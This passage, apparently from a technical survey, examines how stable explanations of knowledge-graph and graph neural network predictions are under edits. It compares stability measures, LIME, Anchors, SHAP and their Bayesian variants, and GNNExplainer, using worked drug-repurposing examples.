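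Jaccard similarity is lower than top-k overlap unless the lists are identical or have nothing in common. Two lists of ten triples that share eight have an overlap of 0.8 and a Jaccard similarity of 8/12, or about 0.67.

Rank correlation compares the whole order. If $n$ triples have no tied scores and triple $e$ moves by $\delta_e$ places, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_e \delta_e^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

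Rank correlation runs from 1, when two rankings are in the same order, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. On a large graph it can be badly misleading, because it gives a move at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top. If the top ten of 1,000 triples change places with the next ten, a user who sees only the top ten gets a completely new explanation, but the rank correlation is still 0.99999.

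The sum of absolute score differences uses the scores themselves. If $\phi_G(e)$ is the score of triple $e$ on graph $G$, and a missing triple scores zero, it is

$$D(G,G') = \sum_{e\in G\cup G'} \lvert\phi_G(e)-\phi_{G'}(e)\rvert$$

*From Graphs to Gradients* (2026), a paper on explaining models of networked physical devices, averages the differences instead of summing them. On a large knowledge graph, averaging makes almost any explainer look stable because most triples score zero both before and after the edit. A total change of 0.8 is an average of 0.16 over five triples but only 0.0008 over a thousand.

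The same edit can register as a large change on one of these measures and a small change on another. Suppose the protein route has a strength of 0.51 and the Drug B route a strength of 0.50, and an edit lowers the first to 0.49. The protein route's Shapley value falls from 0.3825 to 0.3675, while the Drug B route's rises from 0.3725 to 0.3775. The Drug B route now ranks first, so the top-1 overlap is zero, although the scores have moved by only 0.02 in total. The table compares this near-tie with an edit that lowers the protein route from 0.80 to 0.55.

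| | Near-tie | Large change, same leader |
|---|---|---|
| Protein route's strength | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.55 |
| Protein route's Shapley value | 0.3825 → 0.3675 | 0.6000 → 0.4125 |
| Drug B route's Shapley value | 0.3725 → 0.3775 | 0.3000 → 0.3625 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The first explanation is as unstable as possible by top-1 overlap and rank correlation, and the second is perfectly stable, yet the second moved more than twelve times as far by the sum of differences. Which measure is right depends on what the user sees. If an interface shows only the leading route, the near-tie does produce a different explanation, though it is better to show both routes when their scores are so close. Researchers can also choose $k$ so that the cut-off falls in a clear gap between scores.

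Some teams rescale the scores before measuring the distance. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) keep only the edges that can affect the prediction, then scale each list of scores so that its squares add up to 1. This makes it possible to compare explainers whose scores have different ranges, but it discards the overall size of the scores. If an edit halves every score, the rescaled lists are identical, and a user would not learn that the evidence for the prediction had become much weaker.

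### Change per edit

A large edit may reasonably cause a larger change than a small one, so it helps to divide the change in the explanation by the size of the edit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do this with a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. For an explainer $\phi$ and an input $x$, their measure is the steepest change within a radius $\varepsilon$:

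$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} \frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

The measure is local because there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs. For a knowledge graph, the distance between inputs can be the number of changed triples, and the sum of absolute differences can replace the distance between explanations:

$$\hat L_r(G) = \max_{1\le d(G,G')\le r} \frac{D(G,G')}{d(G,G')}$$

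The maximum covers only graphs that pass the prediction check. In the Drug A graph, suppose the check requires only that Disease D remain first, and that it does so after any single deletion. Deleting a protein triple changes the explanation by 0.8, and deleting a Drug B triple changes it by 0.5, so the measure for single deletions is 0.8.

That number alone can't show that the explainer is at fault. These are exact Shapley values, and they moved because the model lost a route. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the measure to compare explainers.

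Unlike with numerical inputs, the denominator, which is the size of the edit, can't shrink towards zero, because no edit is smaller than one triple. For discrete inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose comparing only real examples that lie close together. The natural equivalent for a knowledge graph is to compare it with its own past revisions, which also excludes absurd edits.

Testing one edit at a time is not enough when a graph states the same fact more than once, since deleting one copy may change nothing. Finding such cases requires an $r$ of at least 2, which takes much more computation. A neighbourhood of 1,000 triples allows 1,000 single deletions but 499,500 pairs.

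### The average edit and the worst one

Suppose 99 out of 100 possible edits leave an explanation exactly as it was, and the remaining one replaces it entirely. The average Jaccard similarity is 0.99 and the lowest is zero. A researcher who tries ten of the hundred edits at random has a 90% chance of missing the one that changes the explanation.

The average depends on which edits the researcher samples. If they resemble real updates, it is the better guide to how much next month's database release will change explanations. The worst case matters more if somebody might tamper with the graph, or if a single wrong explanation could do serious harm. Agarwal and colleagues use the worst case in their benchmark, measured as the largest cosine distance between the old and new explanations. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two lists of scores, so it is unaffected by a change that scales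 every score equally, as is the measure of Nerini and colleagues.

Finding the true worst case would usually require trying every edit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for it with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next trial. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for the slower explainers LIME and SHAP. Such a search shows only that the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst edit found. A longer search tends to find a worse edit, so a comparison is fair only if every explainer gets the same number of trials.

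To combine results across edits, Verma and colleagues add up the similarities between the original explanation and those of the altered graphs, weighting each by the quality of the altered graph's explanation. Quality is a mixture of the explanation's fidelity to the model and its resemblance to familiar patterns. The weighting helps their method ignore poor explanations when it searches for a good one. But the total is hard to interpret as a measure of stability because it can rise when the explanations improve without becoming more alike.

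### How published protocols differ

The table compares four protocols, all for graphs with one kind of edge. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) surveys the field and tests five explainers for stability. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) tests counterfactual explainers, which find a set of edges to add or remove to change the prediction.

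| Protocol | Edit | Prediction check | Comparison | Combining the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Two noise nodes, ten times per case | Same prediction | Accuracy against a planted pattern | Absolute value of the average change |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Tiny changes to features and edges | Same label and similar scores or internal vectors | Cosine distance | Worst case |
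| Proszewska and Siddharth | Random edge additions and removals | Same class | Jaccard similarity of nodes | Average |
| Villia and colleagues | Noise in 4% of edges and 4% of nodes | Same prediction | Best Jaccard match of edge changes | Average over graphs that still have a counterfactual |

Yuan and colleagues used artificial graphs in which a small planted pattern determines the right answer. For each node, they attached two noise nodes nearby, left the pattern unchanged, and measured how well the explainer's scores picked out the pattern's edges. They did this ten times and took the absolute value of the average change in accuracy.

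This protocol never compares the two explanations with each other. Suppose the pattern has six edges, and an explainer ranks three of them highest before the edit and the other three highest afterwards. Its accuracy is the same both times, so the protocol counts it as perfectly stable, even though its top three edges are different. Gains and losses in accuracy can also cancel out. If accuracy rises by 0.2 in five of ten trials and falls by 0.2 in the other five, the average change is zero.

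An explainer can also get a good stability score by being consistently wrong. DeepLift, a method from image recognition, had the best stability on both datasets and the worst accuracy. On one dataset its accuracy was 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5, and its stability score was 0.04 (lower is better). The most accurate explainer there, GNN-LRP, had an accuracy of 0.92 and a stability score of 0.19. Yuan and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest treating the stability score as an error bar on the accuracy. That is sensible, but the score then measures how steady the accuracy is rather than how steady the explanation is.

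Villia and colleagues had a different problem because one prediction can have several valid counterfactual explanations. In the Drug A graph, suppose Disease D loses first place only if both routes break. Deleting one of the two protein triples and one of the two Drug B triples would break both, so there are four equally short explanations. If an explainer returns *inhibits* and *resembles* before an irrelevant edit, and *drives* and *treats* after it, the Jaccard similarity is zero even though both explanations were valid before and after the edit.

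Their score, called edge consistency after noise or ECaN, allows for this by comparing every explanation from before the edit with every one from after it and keeping the best match. If $E_{ij}$ is the $j$-th set of edge changes for graph $i$, and $E'_{ik}$ is the $k$-th set for its noisy version, then

$$\text{ECaN} = \frac{1}{x}\sum_{i=1}^{x}\max_{j,k}\frac{|E_{ij}\cap E'_{ik}|}{|E_{ij}\cup E'_{ik}|}$$

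where $x$ is the number of graphs that still have a matching counterfactual after the noise. An explainer that lists all four answers both times scores 1. But it would also score 1 if three of the four disappeared, and an explainer that lists more answers has more chances of a good match.

The noise usually affected only one edge or node, but scores still varied widely between explainers. RSGG-CE scored below 0.07 on all seven datasets. It samples its edge changes from learned probabilities, so some of its instability may come from randomness that would be there even without noise. GCFExplainer, which searches for general rules that cover a whole dataset, scored between 0.90 and 0.98. Part of the reason is the advantage a constant explainer also has, since a rule that covers many graphs is unlikely to change when one of them does.

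ECaN also leaves out every graph that no longer has a matching counterfactual after the noise is added. The explainer CF² found counterfactuals for only about 1% of the graphs in a Twitter dataset, so its score of 0.33 there is based on only a few cases. Villia and colleagues therefore also report the share of graphs that still have a matching counterfactual after the noise, with a confidence interval that widens when there are few cases.

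Papers also differ in what they mean by "stability". Nerini and colleagues use it for agreement between repeated runs on the same input, which Proszewska and Siddharth call consistency and score separately. Others use it for a guarantee that a prediction stays the same when more features are added to those in the explanation. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, use it for how little an explanation's fidelity varies with its size, and never edit the graph. On that measure, their explainer, SeeExplainer, varies by less than a ten-millionth on every dataset. They attribute this to SeeExplainer having no size setting to adjust, so the result is not evidence of how its explanations would respond to a changed edge.

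## What LIME, Anchors and their critics showed about local explanations

Many explainers sample at random, so some of the change in an explanation after an edit comes from the sampling rather than from the edit or the model. Much of what researchers know about this comes from two explainers, LIME and Anchors, and from tests of them. Both treat the model as a black box. They change one input in many random ways, record the model's outputs and summarise the pattern. Their inventors built them for text, images and tables, but a graph's triples can take the place of words or image patches.

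### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a simple model can imitate a complicated one well enough near a single input. They divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message, and then take four steps:

1. Switch off random selections of the parts to make many altered copies of the input.
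2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum with one weight per part.

The weights of the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

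Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the original input, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the original remain in the copy. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the original. $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to allow at most $K$ parts a nonzero weight.

LIME can expose bad reasoning that accuracy figures miss. One classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with either subject.

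### Switching off triples in the Drug A graph

On a knowledge graph, the parts can be triples. This works for models that take the graph as input at prediction time, such as a graph neural network. The Drug A graph has four triples, and each can be kept or removed, so there are 16 possible copies, from the full graph to an empty one. With the route strengths used earlier, the score is 0.9 when both routes are complete, 0.8 when only the protein route is complete, 0.5 when only the Drug B route is complete, and 0 otherwise.

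If each missing triple halves a copy's weight, fitting the sum to all 16 copies gives each protein triple a coefficient of 0.41 and each Drug B triple a coefficient of 0.21. If $K$ is 2, LIME returns the two protein triples.

The simple model fits well for small deletions but poorly for larger ones. Without the *inhibits* triple, it predicts a score of 0.50, which is right. Without both protein triples, it predicts 0.09, but the real score is still 0.5, because removing the second triple from a broken route doesn't lower the score further. A sum of separate weights cannot represent that. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

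The weights also depend on what counts as close:

| How the copies are weighted | Each protein triple | Each Drug B triple |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all weight on the full graph and single deletions | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Each missing triple halves the weight | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| All copies count equally | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| SHAP's weights | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The top row reproduces the removal scores, and the bottom row the Shapley values. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of sum as LIME but weights a copy with $k$ of the $n$ triples by

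$$\pi(k)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

For four triples, this gives copies with one or three triples a weight of 0.25 each and copies with two a weight of 0.125 each. (The full and empty graphs get infinite weight, so the sum must fit them exactly.) An almost empty graph counts as much as an almost complete one, so SHAP values are "local" only in the sense that they explain one prediction.

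On larger graphs there are too many copies to try them all, so both methods have to sample.

### Anchors

LIME doesn't show which other inputs a weight applies to. If "not" has a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", a reader may expect it to be positive in other reviews too. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the weights with a rule. In the paper's example, when a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model almost always predicts that it is positive, whatever the other words are.

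Two numbers describe such a rule. Its precision is the chance that the model repeats its original prediction on a random altered copy that satisfies the rule. Its coverage is the share of all altered copies that satisfy it:

$$\text{prec}(A)=\Pr\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\mid A(z)=1\bigr],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=\Pr\bigl[A(z)=1\bigr]$$

Anchors aims to find the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach a set precision, usually 0.95. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the candidate with the highest estimated precision. *A Sea of Words* (2022) points out that the standard code looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage takes a lot of computation.

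For the Drug A graph, suppose Disease D ranks first whenever at least one route is complete, and each altered copy keeps each triple with a probability of one half. A rule that requires only the *inhibits* triple has a precision of 0.625. Requiring *drives* as well raises the precision to 1, with a coverage of one quarter. The two Drug B triples make a rule with the same precision and coverage. Because all four single-triple rules tie at 0.625 in the first round, random sampling determines which triple the search picks first, and therefore which route it ends up with. Two runs on an unchanged graph could return correct explanations that have no triple in common.

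An anchor is useful for studying edits because it predicts which ones will leave the model's answer unchanged. As long as the protein route is intact, deleting other triples should not change the prediction of Disease D. However, copies made by deletion provide no evidence about added triples. The precision is also an average over the random copies. Suppose a rule fails only when five particular triples outside it are all missing. That happens in about 3% of the copies, so the rule passes the 0.95 test, but deleting those five triples changes the prediction every time.

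Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, speed up Anchors by storing a rough early version of each rule. For a new input, they take the rule stored for the most similar earlier input, replace its conditions with the nearest equivalents, and add conditions until the rule is precise enough. When explaining the language model Llama 3 (8B), this was 8.74 times faster than Anchors alone and used 87% fewer samples. On a graph that changes a little every day, starting from yesterday's rule might also make explanations steadier, since a tie like the one above would tend to be broken the same way each time. But an old rule might survive after a better one becomes available.

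### GraphLIME and link prediction

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020), the best-known adaptation of LIME to graphs, explains a graph neural network's prediction for one node using node features, and doesn't score edges. It collects the features of the nodes within a few steps, along with the model's output for each, then looks for the features that vary with the output. In a citation network, for example, the features might be the words in each paper.

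To choose the features, they use a method called HSIC Lasso. For each feature $k$, it builds a table $\bar K^{(k)}$ of how similar every pair of neighbours is on that feature, and it builds a table $\bar L$ of how similar the model's outputs are. It then finds the non-negative weights $\beta_k$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\Bigl\lVert \bar L-\sum_k\beta_k\bar K^{(k)}\Bigr\rVert^2+\rho\sum_k\beta_k$$

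The parameter $\rho$ controls how strongly the method favours using few features. The explanation consists of the features with the largest weights. Unlike a weighted sum of the features themselves, the method can detect nonlinear relationships between a feature and the output.

GraphLIME has an advantage for stability because it samples real nodes rather than random alterations. If it uses the whole neighbourhood, running it twice on the same graph should give the same explanation. An edit can still change the explanation by bringing new nodes into the neighbourhood. GraphLIME is also designed to drop one of two near-duplicate features, and a small change in the neighbourhood could switch which one it drops.

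Its main limitation on a knowledge graph is that it can't identify which triples matter. For Drug A, it could show that molecular weight matters but not that the link to Protein P does. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) extends the method to the graph's structure, and *QGraphLIME* (2025) applies the idea to graph neural networks that run on quantum computers. The structural version compares predictions on many altered graphs and can select connected groups of nodes or edges. That would suit the Drug A routes, but it again relies on random alterations.

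Link prediction with an embedding model is harder to explain, because switching off a triple does not change vectors that are already trained. Jiang and Deng (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind Structural Influences on Link Prediction*, apply LIME to the vectors instead. They alter the numbers in the subject, relation and object vectors, fit a weighted sum to the resulting scores, and add up the sizes of the weights for each vector. They use these totals to find out whether scores on a standard benchmark are more sensitive to the entities or to the relation. The totals do not identify any facts behind a prediction.

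In *LinkLogic*, Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024) use paths of facts to explain a score computed from vectors. To explain a triple such as (Maria Mozart, parent, Leopold Mozart), they add random noise to the vectors for Maria and Leopold 1,000 times. Each time, they record the triple's score and the scores of nearby paths, such as the one from Maria to her mother Anna and on to Anna's husband Leopold. They then fit a weighted sum, with only positive weights, that predicts the triple's score from the path scores. Paths whose scores rise and fall with the triple's score become the explanation.

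LinkLogic was tested on a graph of people with 13 relations. For true facts, it returned 1.9 paths on average, but the fitted sum explained only 29% of the variation in scores on held-out noisy copies. For false facts, it explained 1%. The paths were often sensible. On family relations, where common sense supplies the right answers, the top-ranked path was about 40% more relevant than a simple baseline's. So LinkLogic was better at finding plausible reasons than at reproducing the model's behaviour.

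If a curator deletes a triple from the graph but the model stays frozen, LinkLogic can also keep using that triple in its explanations. It scores paths with the model's vectors, so the triples in a path need not be in the graph. Such an explanation is faithful to the model, which still depends on what it learned from the triple, but a user who looks the fact up in the graph will not find it.

*Hakken* (2026), a system for predicting scientific discoveries, comes closer to switching off triples in a trained embedding model. It trains a graph neural network once to reproduce the original model's scores, then adds triples to the network's input or removes them to estimate how the original's scores would change after retraining. This avoids a new training run for every candidate explanation. But two models can give similar scores on the current graph but different scores after a triple is removed,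 so the estimates need checking against real retraining.

### Sampling noise and real sensitivity

An explanation can be unstable in two ways. It may change when someone runs the explainer again on the same input, because of sampling noise. It may also change when the input changes slightly, even if the explainer uses enough samples to make that noise negligible.

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant copies little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified random sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues ran LIME on one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict rearrest, and got contradictory feature rankings with 100 samples and with 2,000.

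In the Drug A graph, sampling noise can look like a response to an edit. Suppose a curator adds Drug B's manufacturer, which the model doesn't use. If LIME used every possible copy with the weights in the table's second or third row, the new triple would get exactly zero and the other triples' weights would stay the same. With 100 random copies, all counting equally, every triple's weight, including the new one's, would typically be off by about 0.04 in either direction. A stability test would then record a change even though the edit had no effect on the model's output.

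Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments made the instability of explanations between nearby inputs a well-known problem. On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points. On images of handwritten digits, a little random noise barely changed the classifier's confidence but greatly changed some explanations. LIME was the most sensitive method in the worst-case search, which they attributed to it scoring whole patches of an image and leaving most of them out of the explanation.

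They concluded that most of the methods were not robust, and that those querying the model on altered inputs were less stable than gradient-based ones. The comparison was partly unfair to LIME and SHAP, because the measure divides the difference between two explanations by the distance between their inputs, which can magnify sampling noise. If noise alone makes two explanations differ by 0.05, and their inputs are 0.01 apart, the measure gives a rate of change of 5. The paper gives no baseline from repeated runs on the same input, so it is hard to tell how much of the instability was noise.

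Sampling noise can't explain all of the instability. In one of their examples, they altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the model's confidence in the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. A gradient explanation, which involves no sampling, still changed greatly.

The division can't magnify noise in this way on a knowledge graph, because the smallest possible edit is one triple. A researcher can reduce the noise further by using the same random deletions before and after an edit. This isolates the effect of the edit but hides variation that a user would see in practice.

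### Putting error bars on an explanation

Slack and colleagues deal with sampling noise by measuring it. Their method treats the model's output on each altered copy as a weighted sum plus an error:

$$y=\phi^{\top}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

The weights $\phi$ are the explanation. The error has a smaller variance for copies that LIME would count as close, so those copies influence the result more. The method starts with a broad range of possible values for $\phi$ and $\sigma^2$ and uses Bayesian updating to narrow it with the samples. Each feature then gets a credible interval, a range that contains its weight with a stated probability, such as 95%. The method is called BayesLIME when it uses LIME's closeness weights and BayesSHAP when it uses SHAP's.

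Slack and colleagues tested the 95% intervals by computing them from 100 samples and checking how often they contained the value computed from 10,000. The ideal rate is 95%. Across two tabular datasets and several kinds of image, the rate ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP.

The intervals also make it possible to estimate how many samples an explanation needs. After $S$ initial samples, the number still to collect is

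$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,\bigl[W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\bigr]^2}-S$$

In this formula, $s^2$ is the average squared error of the weighted sum, with closer copies counting more, and $\bar\pi$ is the average closeness weight. $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width.

In the Drug A graph, if all copies count equally, $\bar\pi$ is 1 and the average squared error is 0.04625. After 100 samples, each weight is uncertain by about 0.08 either way. The intervals would be roughly 0.27 to 0.43 for a protein triple and 0.12 to 0.28 for a Drug B triple, so they overlap slightly and the ranking isn't quite settled. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.05 takes about 284 samples in all, or 184 more, after which the intervals no longer overlap. (Nobody would sample here, since 16 queries give the exact answer. The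 formula is useful for neighbourhoods with hundreds of triples.)

The number of samples needed can vary a lot from one input to the next. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 samples at the lowest level of certainty and from 200 to 20,000 at higher levels. The usual practice of using a fixed number of samples would therefore be wasteful for some predictions and provide far too few for others.

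Slack and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed. Their "focused sampling" generates a pool of altered copies and favours those for which the current explanation's predictions are most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the explanations settled after a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random sampling.

They then repeated the 2018 stability test on 40 inputs from each of four datasets. The Bayesian versions were 53% more stable on average than ordinary LIME and SHAP with the same number of samples, though BayesSHAP made no significant difference on one credit dataset. The Bayesian statistics alone can't explain the gain because, as they note, the central estimate is the same as LIME's or SHAP's when the closeness weights are the same. The gain presumably comes from focused sampling, which suggests that a good part of the instability between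 nearby inputs was sampling noise.

In a user study, 31 people tried to recognise digits after the researchers covered the parts that an explanation marked as most important. They made errors 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME and 25.7% with LIME, which suggests that BayesLIME picked out parts that matter more. The difference was statistically significant, but the study used only 15 images.

An explanation can have narrow intervals and still be unfaithful to the model. The "true" values in these tests are the weights of the best-fitting sum, and even that sum may describe the model badly. For the Drug A graph, more samples would shrink the intervals around 0.35 and 0.20 almost to zero, but the average squared error would stay at 0.04625. The method reports the uncertainty due to this error separately from the intervals, and a user should see both.

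### A proof of smoothness, with a correction

Even without noise, LIME's explanation can change sharply between nearby inputs if the model's output does. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved a limit on how sharply explanations can change for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, two methods that average over a neighbourhood of the input. SmoothGrad averages gradients. C-LIME is a version of LIME for numerical inputs that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to copies of the input and weights all the copies equally.

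They first showed that the two give identical explanations when the number of samples is large. They then showed that the explanation can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. The constant they published is

$$L=\frac{\lVert\nabla f\rVert_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where $\lVert\nabla f\rVert_{\max}$ is the model's steepest slope. More noise or a gentler model makes the explanation steadier, and the number of features doesn't matter.

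The published constant is too small because one step of the proof confuses two measures of the difference between probability distributions, one of which is twice the other. Correcting that step gives $\lVert\nabla f\rVert_{\max}/\sigma$. For example, with $\sigma=1$ and $f(x)=|x|$, whose slope is never steeper than 1, the explanation moves from 0 to about 0.080 between $x=0$ and $x=0.1$. The published constant allows a change of only 0.05, while the corrected one allows 0.1. The main conclusion, that smoothing limits instability, still holds.

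The limit applies to the average over infinitely many samples. In experiments on bankruptcy and online shopping data, explanations of neighbouring inputs became more similar as the number of samples grew. SmoothGrad was steady at about 200 samples, while C-LIME needed more and remained somewhat less robust.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to a graph, because you can't add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a triple. It can apply to the vectors of an embedding model. If TransE uses Euclidean distance, its score has a steepest slope of $\sqrt3$ across its three vectors, so a C-LIME explanation of those vectors can't change faster than $\sqrt3/\sigma$. This bound is little help with retraining, which can move the vectors a long way even when the graph has hardly changed.

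For triples that are simply present or absent, the limit on Shapley values that follows from the proof by Khan and colleagues is a closer equivalent. With the weights in the second and third rows of the table, and with every possible copy included, a triple's LIME weight is the average effect of adding it to copies that lack it. The same limit therefore applies to that weight. It is set by the largest change in the model's score on any copy, including copies with most of their triples missing, where the model may behave erratically.

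### Graphs that would never occur

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed that these explainers can misreport what a model does on real inputs because they query it on unnatural ones. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet et al., 2025) reproduced this result almost exactly on COMPAS. The problem can arise even when nobody intends to deceive, because training does not ensure that a model behaves sensibly on inputs unlike its training data, and an explainer that relies on such inputs will mix the model's behaviour on them into its explanation.

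Deleting triples at random raises the same worry. Keeping each triple in a neighbourhood of 1,000 with a probability of one half produces copies that nearly all have between 450 and 550 triples. Real updates are very different, since most Wikidata revisions delete no triples. Weighting copies by their closeness to the full graph can't fix this if none of them are close. LIME's original procedure does better because it varies the number of parts it keeps, but only about 1% of its copies would be within ten deletions of the full graph. A sample of 5,000 would therefore include only about 50 such copies for estimating as many as 1,000 weights.

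Large deletions can also change how much the remaining triples matter. Suppose Drug A resembles ten drugs, including Drug B, and the model averages their messages as TxGNN does. In the real graph, Drug B's message makes up a tenth of the average. In copies that keep Drug B but lose about half of the other nine, it makes up a fifth on average. LIME would then measure Drug B's importance in graphs where it has twice its usual influence.

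Random deletion can also separate facts that always occur together. If every *treats* triple in a graph has an inverse *is treated by* triple, the model never sees one without the other during training. Deleting only one of them is a small edit by count, but it produces a kind of graph unlike any the model was trained on.

Explainers can use more realistic alterations. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words with similar ones of the same grammatical type so that the altered sentences still made sense, though they admitted that their altered images were quite unrealistic. The equivalent for a triple would be to replace Protein P with another protein instead of deleting the link. This keeps the number of links the same, but it adds a false fact, and the new protein might create another route to Disease D. Deleting only a few triples at a time avoids both problems, but it can miss routes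 when any one of them is enough to support the prediction. The graph's past revisions are less useful here than in a stability test, because few of them will have changed the facts behind any one prediction.

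## Edits to the input of a trained graph neural network

LIME and Anchors use only a model's outputs. Most explainers for graph neural networks also use the model's gradients or internal vectors. Researchers have tested the stability of these explainers more directly, by editing the input graph of a trained network. These are all frozen-model edits, and almost all of the graphs have only one kind of edge.

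### How an edge mask becomes an explanation

GNNExplainer, the best known of these methods, gives every edge $e$ a weight $m_e$ between 0 and 1, which scales the messages that pass along it. Together the weights form a mask. GNNExplainer adjusts the mask by gradient descent until it keeps few edges but still leads the network to its original answer. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, describe the loss that such explainers minimise as a prediction error plus a penalty on the mask. For GNNExplainer it amounts to

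$$\mathcal L(M)=-\log P_M(y)+\sum_e\bigl[\lambda\,m_e+\mu\,H(m_e)\bigr]$$

$P_M(y)$ is the probability that the network gives its original answer $y$ on the masked graph, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping an edge. $H(m)=-m\log m-(1-m)\log(1-m)$ is the entropy of an edge weight $m$. It is highest at 0.5, so the term with $\mu$ pushes weights towards 0 or 1. Li, Pang and colleagues print that term with the opposite sign, which would push weights towards 0.5. The $k$ edges with the highest weights form the explanation.

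PGExplainer minimises a similar loss, but only once, for many predictions together. It trains a small network that computes an edge's weight from the vectors of the two nodes the edge connects. After an edit, PGExplainer applies the same trained network to the new graph, while GNNExplainer has to search for a new mask.

### Where an edit enters

Most obviously, an edit changes the messages: adding a triple adds a message, and deleting a triple removes its message.

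An edit can also change the strength of messages along edges that nobody touched. Many of the tests use a graph convolutional network, or GCN, which multiplies the message between nodes $i$ and $j$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. In the Drug A graph every entity has two neighbours, so every edge has a factor of 1/3. If a curator adds Drug A's manufacturer, Drug A has three neighbours, and the factor for its links to Protein P and Drug B falls to 0.29. A GCN would therefore weaken both routes by 13% at that step because of a fact that has nothing to do with the disease. TxGNN averages within each relation instead, so a new *made by* triple would leave the shares of the *inhibits* and *resembles* triples as they were.

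Finally, the edit can change which mask has the lowest loss. Suppose the protein route has a strength of 0.51 and the Drug B route a strength of 0.50, each triple kept adds 0.25 to the loss, and every weight ends up at 0 or 1. Keeping only the protein route gives a loss of 1.17, keeping only the Drug B route gives 1.19, and keeping both gives 1.28, so the explanation is the protein route. If an edit lowers that route's strength to 0.49, its loss rises to 1.21, and the best mask keeps only the Drug B route. The same edit moves the Shapley values of the two routes by only 0.02 in total, but it switches all four mask weights from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

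Each single-route mask is also a local minimum, so gradient descent can stop at either one, depending on the starting weights. GNNExplainer could therefore switch from one route to the other when rerun on an unchanged graph. This is true however many kinds of edge the graph has, so it applies to knowledge graphs too.

### Bounds on how far an explanation can move

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju derived limits on the instability of three kinds of explanation. They compare a node $u$ with a slightly altered copy $u'$, which has a little noise in its features and a small chance of rewired edges, and for which the network makes the same prediction. An explanation $\mathbf E$ is stable if

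$$\mathcal D(\mathbf E_u,\mathbf E_{u'})\le\delta$$

where $\mathcal D$ is a distance between explanations and $\delta$ is very small.

For a gradient explanation, which scores each feature by how steeply the network's training loss responds to it, the bound is

$$\lVert\nabla f(x_{u'})-\nabla f(x_u)\rVert\le\gamma\,\lVert x_{u'}-x_u\rVert,\qquad \gamma=\lVert y-\hat y\rVert\,\lVert W_{fc}\rVert\,\lVert W_a^1\rVert\prod_{l}\lVert W_a^l\rVert$$

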